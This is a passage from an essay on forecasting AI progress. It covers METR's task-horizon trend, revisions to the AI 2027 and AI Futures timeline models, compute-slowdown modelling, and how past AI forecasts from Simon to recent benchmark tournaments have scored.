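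Calculating backwards from 2025 supports the point about weak data. Task length took 72 months to rise from GPT-2's two seconds to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour. The accelerating curve gives 96 months for the same rise, and a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives 49, so the actual figure is between the two. METR compared the shapes directly and found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did.

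Lifland agreed with some of the criticisms and revised the model. He kept the accelerating curve as a possibility because the case for it had never been based mainly on how well it fit the data. That is a reasonable defence of including the curve, but it means that much of the forecast depended on a judgement about the nature of long tasks, with little data to support it.

### Grading the scenario

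*AI 2027* contained many numerical predictions, which its authors later checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that the measured quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and in July they revised this to about 75 per cent. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The result depends on the averaging method. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent on the February data, but Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred averaging by category, which gives 58 to 66 per cent. They were grading their own work, though they chose the method that gave lower figures. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 per cent, it would finish around the end of 2028.

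### The AI Futures model

At the end of 2025 the group replaced its timelines model with the AI Futures model, which forecasts the arrival of an *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model uses the time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. It then accounts for AI speeding up the research that produces its successors.

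In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that by April Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

Assuming simple exponential growth from an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours, reaching the threshold takes 62 months with the old figures and 39 with the new ones. Lowering the threshold alone shortens this by 9 months, and shortening the doubling time alone does so by 17. Kokotajlo could base the new doubling time on several new models, but the threshold is still a guess.

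By August the authors themselves saw "huge weaknesses" in relying on the horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also still disagree about how much the doublings should speed up, which can change the forecast enormously. The authors added two other indicators, revenue and *coding uplift*, meaning how much faster programmers work with AI. They extrapolate the growth of uplift minus one, which is 0.5 if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast.

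### A forecast moved by one report

In November the group changed its forecast again because of evidence from inside Anthropic. METR staff had examined the company's data from August to October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI. It was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

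Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the gain, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take the report to mean that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their August model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance by November, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings. They now use several methods to forecast when a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which would let a company do without human researchers, will arrive.

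| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, using only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the growth of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated work | late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |

In the update, Kokotajlo and his co-authors all now expect this system in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of it before 2029. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. The methods' agreement is weaker support than it seems, because several rely on Anthropic's figures or METR's reading of them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under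 50 per cent and worries that people are overreacting to a single report.

The update still relies on extrapolation but makes little use of METR's time horizon. The forecasters now use indicators closer to AI research, which have much shorter records and come mostly from the companies that sell the models.

### If compute grows more slowly

The length of tasks that AI systems can complete grew while developers were rapidly increasing their compute, and they may be unable to sustain that increase beyond about 2030. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, concludes that either AI will reach AGI by about then or progress will slow.

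Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's trend. In their model the horizon depends on effective compute, in which $A$ is the gain from better algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-b}\,E^{\lambda}$$

Here $E$ is the compute that developers use for experiments, $\lambda$ measures how much using more of it helps, and $b$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{b}$. This rate stays constant only if $E^{\lambda}$ and $A^{b}$ grow equally fast, which requires algorithms to grow at $\lambda/b$ times the rate of experimental compute.

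Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep a fixed share of total compute. Since the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the horizon's growth rate must then be proportional to that of compute. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon's doubling time increases from seven months to fourteen months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one step of the argument on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used the same methods but different amounts of compute. Horizons increased with compute roughly as the theory requires over about four orders of magnitude of compute, although the gains shrank slightly for the largest models. The researchers' estimate implies that ten times the training compute, without better algorithms, multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. They call the evidence consistent with the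 theory but not decisive.

The forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending plans, under which the company's compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI systems would then reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80 per cent success, they would reach it seven years later than on the simple trend. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the wait falls after the slowdown begins.

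The delays depend heavily on the seven-month doubling time. If the horizon doubled every four months starting from Opus 4.6, AI would reach a one-month horizon in about May 2027 at 50 per cent success and in early 2028 at 80 per cent, before the slowdown had much effect.

METR's findings at Anthropic also challenge the assumption that compute is the only input to better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately leave out research labour, so in their model AI can't speed up progress by doing research unless there are more chips. When they add human researchers, halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent, but that version doesn't include research done by AI. If AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration and faster growth in compute caused none, the model omits an input that already has a significant effect on progress.

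A slowdown in the growth of compute could still delay AI systems' ability to complete longer tasks. On the four-month trend, they would reach the one-year horizon that Kokotajlo requires for an Automated Coder in about May 2029. If the growth of compute halved at the start of 2028 and AI researchers did nothing to make up for it, that date would move to about August 2030.

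## How forecasts of AI have scored

A single forecast can succeed by luck or fail for an unusual reason, so researchers have also studied large collections of AI forecasts. As long as nobody has built AGI, every date predicted for it has either passed without AGI or is still in the future. Researchers therefore look for patterns in the dates, or score forecasts of smaller events whose outcomes are known.

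### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found 257 predictions about AI in the literature since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave even odds, or the median answer of a group. AI Impacts, a research group that later cleaned up the data, notes in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that this method could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, though people probably mean much the same by them.

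Of the 95 dates, 34 were between 16 and 25 years ahead. One popular explanation is that a date 20 years away makes a researcher's work seem important but is too distant to be disproved during their career. There is little support for another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts likewise found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait.

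The predicted dates for AGI varied widely. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives a standard deviation of 26 years for dates up to 2100. Whenever AGI arrives, the root mean square error of those dates will be at least 26 years, because the error is smallest if AGI arrives in their average year, when it equals the standard deviation.

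Fifteen of the dates had passed by 2012, and those failed forecasts had about the same lead times as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala suspected that the newer forecasts had the same faults. The similarity suggests that forecasters' habits hadn't changed, but the newer dates could still be right. A forecast of AGI in twenty years was wrong in 1960, but the same forecast made in 2010 would be right if AGI arrives in 2030.

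### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's paper also reported that experts and non-experts gave indistinguishable dates. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to an apparently misread spreadsheet column labeled "expert authority". The label seems to have meant that a prediction relied on an expert's intuition without further argument. The published data had no column for expertise, and 62 predictions had the "expert authority" label, exactly the number of experts in the paper. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared as both experts and non-experts, because they sometimes gave reasons and sometimes didn't. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

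Armstrong then regrouped the forecasters by what they worked on:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers are the least likely of the groups to expect a very long wait. This may be because they know more, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Armstrong still saw a preference for forecasts of 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", but he warned that the data were very sparse.

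AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and predictions the same person had repeated within ten years, then added a few others, leaving 65 predictions. Dates in public statements were roughly a decade earlier than those in surveys of similar people, perhaps because people with startling views are more eager to publish them. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found that about 70 per cent of the 65 came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one man's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Starting the search in a different community might have revealed different patterns.

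Armstrong and colleagues had another reason to distrust experts' dates. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody gets such feedback on a date for AGI. Experts often do better if they write down a simple model and use its result, which is a reason to prefer extrapolation to intuition. But a trend in computer power can predict AGI only if money and hard work are enough to build it. If AGI also needs a new idea, the forecaster has to predict when someone will have it, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture.

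Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a trend that has no known cause by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still have held. Moore's law does well on this test, since few small changes would have stopped it while technological civilisation continued. Hanson's sequence of growth periods does badly, because a different climate or less coal in Europe could have shifted the dates of the farming and industrial revolutions by centuries. The result depends on the tester's view of history, so Armstrong and colleagues offer the test as a way to expose hidden assumptions, not to refute a model.

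### Wording that nobody can score

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies that had scored forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found little he could learn from them, partly because many of the forecasts were too vague. One, from 1964, was that "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" would exist by 2000. It is unclear whether a chess computer or a program that could only pass IQ tests would count, or whether the machine would have to be close to AGI. A 1980 forecast that world population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 is easier to score, because it can be compared with the actual figure of 6.1 billion.

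Even precise forecasts may be hard to judge. Few of the old forecasters said how confident they were, so nobody can measure their calibration. A high score may also reflect easy questions. In *futurist predictions*, Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a perfect score and explains that Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions and bet against other people's bad ones. Muehlhauser recommends comparing forecasts with a baseline, such as a straight-line extension of the past trend, but the studies he found rarely allowed this.

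### Kurzweil's marks

Ray Kurzweil made enough predictions for specific years to score his accuracy. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world of 2009, 2019 and later years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 per cent of the total.

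Armstrong and colleagues divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them in random order. The volunteers accepted anything that had come true by 2011. In 2020 a separate group of 34 volunteers assessed 105 of the predictions for 2019, with the results given in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

| Volunteers' verdict | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
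|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

Counting "weakly true" as correct, Kurzweil scored 42 per cent at a lead time of ten years and 24 per cent at twenty.

The score Kurzweil gave himself is twice as high, partly because he read his predictions generously. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) cites his 2005 claim that computers would "disappear" by 2010 and that people would have images written directly to their retinas. He could call the first part technically correct because everyday objects had tiny processors inside them.

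A score of 42 per cent is still respectable. *Assessing Kurzweil*, which reports the 2009 results, notes that even 30 per cent would be much better than chance, because these weren't yes-or-no questions. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Kurzweil's model, in which computing keeps improving exponentially, deserves more trust than his personal judgement. Many of his misses for 2019 involved virtual reality, such as phone calls with 3D images so convincing that people couldn't tell whether the caller was in the room. Computing also became cheaper more slowly than he expected, but faster chips alone wouldn't have made people want such calls.

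### Science-fiction writers and 25-year questions

In 2022 Arb Research, a consultancy, scored technological predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov and Clarke were right in a little under half of the unambiguous cases, and Heinlein in about a third. Holden Karnofsky, who had commissioned the work, judged in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* (2022) that the record gave no reason to dismiss long-range forecasting. But the three writers rarely stated probabilities.

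The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by writing his questions in advance. He asked experts on world politics to give probabilities for periods of up to 25 years, and gave each question a fixed set of possible answers so that he could compare the experts with random guessing. His 2005 book mostly covered forecasts of one to five years. Muehlhauser found that the experts' accuracy declined less than he had assumed from the common claim that the book shows it falling to chance within five years.

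In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published results for the longer periods, using forecasts from 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster with the length of the forecast on topics where specialists had no advantage even at short range. The team had chosen things that rarely change, so the specialists' success may not carry over to AI. But if the finding about accuracy holds more widely, short-range tests can show where long-range expertise is worth looking for.

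### Benchmarks since 2021

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four AI benchmarks over the next four years. One was MATH, a set of school mathematics competition problems, on which the best model then scored about 7 per cent. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent by June 2022 and 52 per cent by June 2025. Google's Minerva scored 50 per cent in June 2022, nearly reaching in one year the score they had expected after four. On the MMLU knowledge test, the forecasters expected 57 per cent in 2022, and the result was 68. Only one of the four benchmarks, which measures how well image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them, improved more slowly than expected. In *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), Steinhardt wrote that he had expected even less progress than the forecasters did.

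The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, the sample was 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various catastrophic risks. One question asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025.

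The Institute's follow-up that year gave the average probability each group had assigned to the progress that occurred. The experts in this comparison specialized in AI.

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY, questions on long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four benchmarks, the superforecasters more so. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, progress in language models surprised most experts in both 2022 and 2023. The Institute now surveys a standing panel. In 2026 it wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

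Forecasts on earlier questions don't show the same error. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect progress too soon.

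The direction of the error also depends on the task. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares researchers' forecasts of when AI would reach various milestones with what happened. AI could write simple sorting programs in Python in 2021, five years ahead of the forecast, and answer open-ended factual questions in 2022, four years ahead. But researchers had expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as people by about 2021, and it had done neither when the article appeared.

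### Optimists since 1957

Forecasts of AI replacing people have more often been too early. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1960 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Muehlhauser read this much-quoted line in context and doubts that Simon meant AGI, since Simon expected people to keep their greatest economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. Even if he did not mean AGI, machines in 1980 could not do all the work a man can do.

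Another famous forecast may have been made up. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article had other errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky had written in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation".

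A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence of opinion at the time. About 27 per cent expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that. The 50 years ended in 2022 without AGI, so about 59 per cent were too optimistic, though most of the others could still be right.

Few researchers published dates after those early failures. The MIRI search found only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computer power to predict when it would match an estimate of the brain's. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement about AI in the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks rather than AGI.

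Picking the right forecaster in advance would have been hard. Armstrong and colleagues consider the 1955 proposal for the first AI conference, held at Dartmouth College, very plausible for its time. Leading experts wrote it and had a sensible research plan, but they badly underestimated the problems. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, correctly argued that the programs of the day would be unable to handle ambiguity and context, but he wrongly suggested that digital computers might be near their limits.

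Some later forecasts have also been too optimistic. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ radiologists. *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress for its first year than occurred, although Cotra's model, from a few years earlier, greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve.

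These errors needn't contradict the recent underestimates. Forecasters could underestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise and still overestimate how soon AI will replace workers, because an AI can read scans accurately long before it can talk to patients, handle unusual cases and do the rest of a radiologist's work.

### What fraction of the way?

Starting in 2012, Robin Hanson asked AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability over the past 20 years, rather than asking them to predict a date. Researchers have watched that progress themselves, so they might judge it better than the future. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, and AI Impacts calculated 372 years from his collected responses.

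The division is valid only if every percentage point takes equally long. Suppose instead that a subfield's progress is proportional to a quantity that doubles every two years, and that the subfield has reached 5 per cent of human level after 20 years. Linear extrapolation would put human level another 380 years away. With doubling, the subfield would get there in less than nine years, because 5 per cent is 4.3 doublings short of 100.

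Extending the straight line also implies an absurd amount of computing. The compute available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold in the 20 years they were judging. At that pace, it would grow by a factor of $10^{56}$ in 372 years. Starting from GPT-3's training run, the total would be about $10^{79}$ FLOP, some 38 orders of magnitude more than Cotra's estimate for all of evolution. It is much more plausible that the percentages will rise faster in future than that AI needs so much more computation than evolution did.

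The results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts put similar questions to a larger group of researchers in 2016 and got a figure of 36 years overall, but 142 years from those with at least 20 years in their subfield. Two thirds of the whole group said progress was accelerating, compared with 44 per cent of those in Hanson's sample who answered this question.

### Dates in 2026

The best-known current forecasts are still decades apart, partly because they define AGI differently.

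| Source | What has to happen | Earlier median | Latest median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) |
| AI Impacts survey | Full automation of labour | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | early 2040s (early 2022) | August 2028 (July 2026) |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | 2052 (early 2022) | October 2032 (July 2026) |
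| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | no comparable figure | 2050, if before 2100 (spring 2026) |

In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the median forecast for when AI would outperform people at every task was 2061. The median hardly changed in the 2022 survey, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. A change in wording is unlikely to explain that shift, because AI Impacts kept its wording nearly the same between surveys. Wording can matter, however, and Sarma and colleagues warn that different wordings of the same question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

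Metaculus's weaker definition of AGI requires one system that can pass a fairly easy conversation test, do well on a language test and an American college-entrance mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. The stronger definition adds a harder conversation test, programming, expert knowledge and the assembly of a model car. The forecast dates for both are much earlier than they were in early 2022. Most of the change for the weaker definition came within months, and its median has stayed within a few years of 2028 since.

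The Institute's panel sets a demanding standard for AGI, which must be better than nine in ten professionals at every mainly non-physical occupation. In its June 2026 report, the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that there will be agreement before 2100 that AGI exists, which works out at roughly 40 per cent by 2050. Assuming agreement comes before 2100, the superforecasters' median date is 2047. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only about a 20 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed. The questions differ, but superforecasters too seem to have moved towards earlier dates.

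Sarma and colleagues think the shift is a stronger signal because several methods agree on its direction. But forecasters read one another, and they all saw the same language models. Repeated revisions in one direction are also a warning sign, because forecasters who had already used all their evidence should be about as likely to move the date later as earlier.

### From test scores to an AGI date

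The tournament results are some evidence for trusting the AI experts over the superforecasters. On the Olympiad question, the experts gave the actual outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1 on similar questions. Multiplying the ratios for all four benchmarks gives about 65 to 1, but this assumes that the results are independent. Better language models raised all four scores, so together the results may provide little more evidence than one of them would alone.

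Resolved questions are most useful for correcting a growth rate. They don't help estimate the threshold for AGI, so two forecasters who had predicted every benchmark correctly could still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Similarly, the Institute found no meaningful relationship between how accurate the tournament's participants were on the resolved questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.
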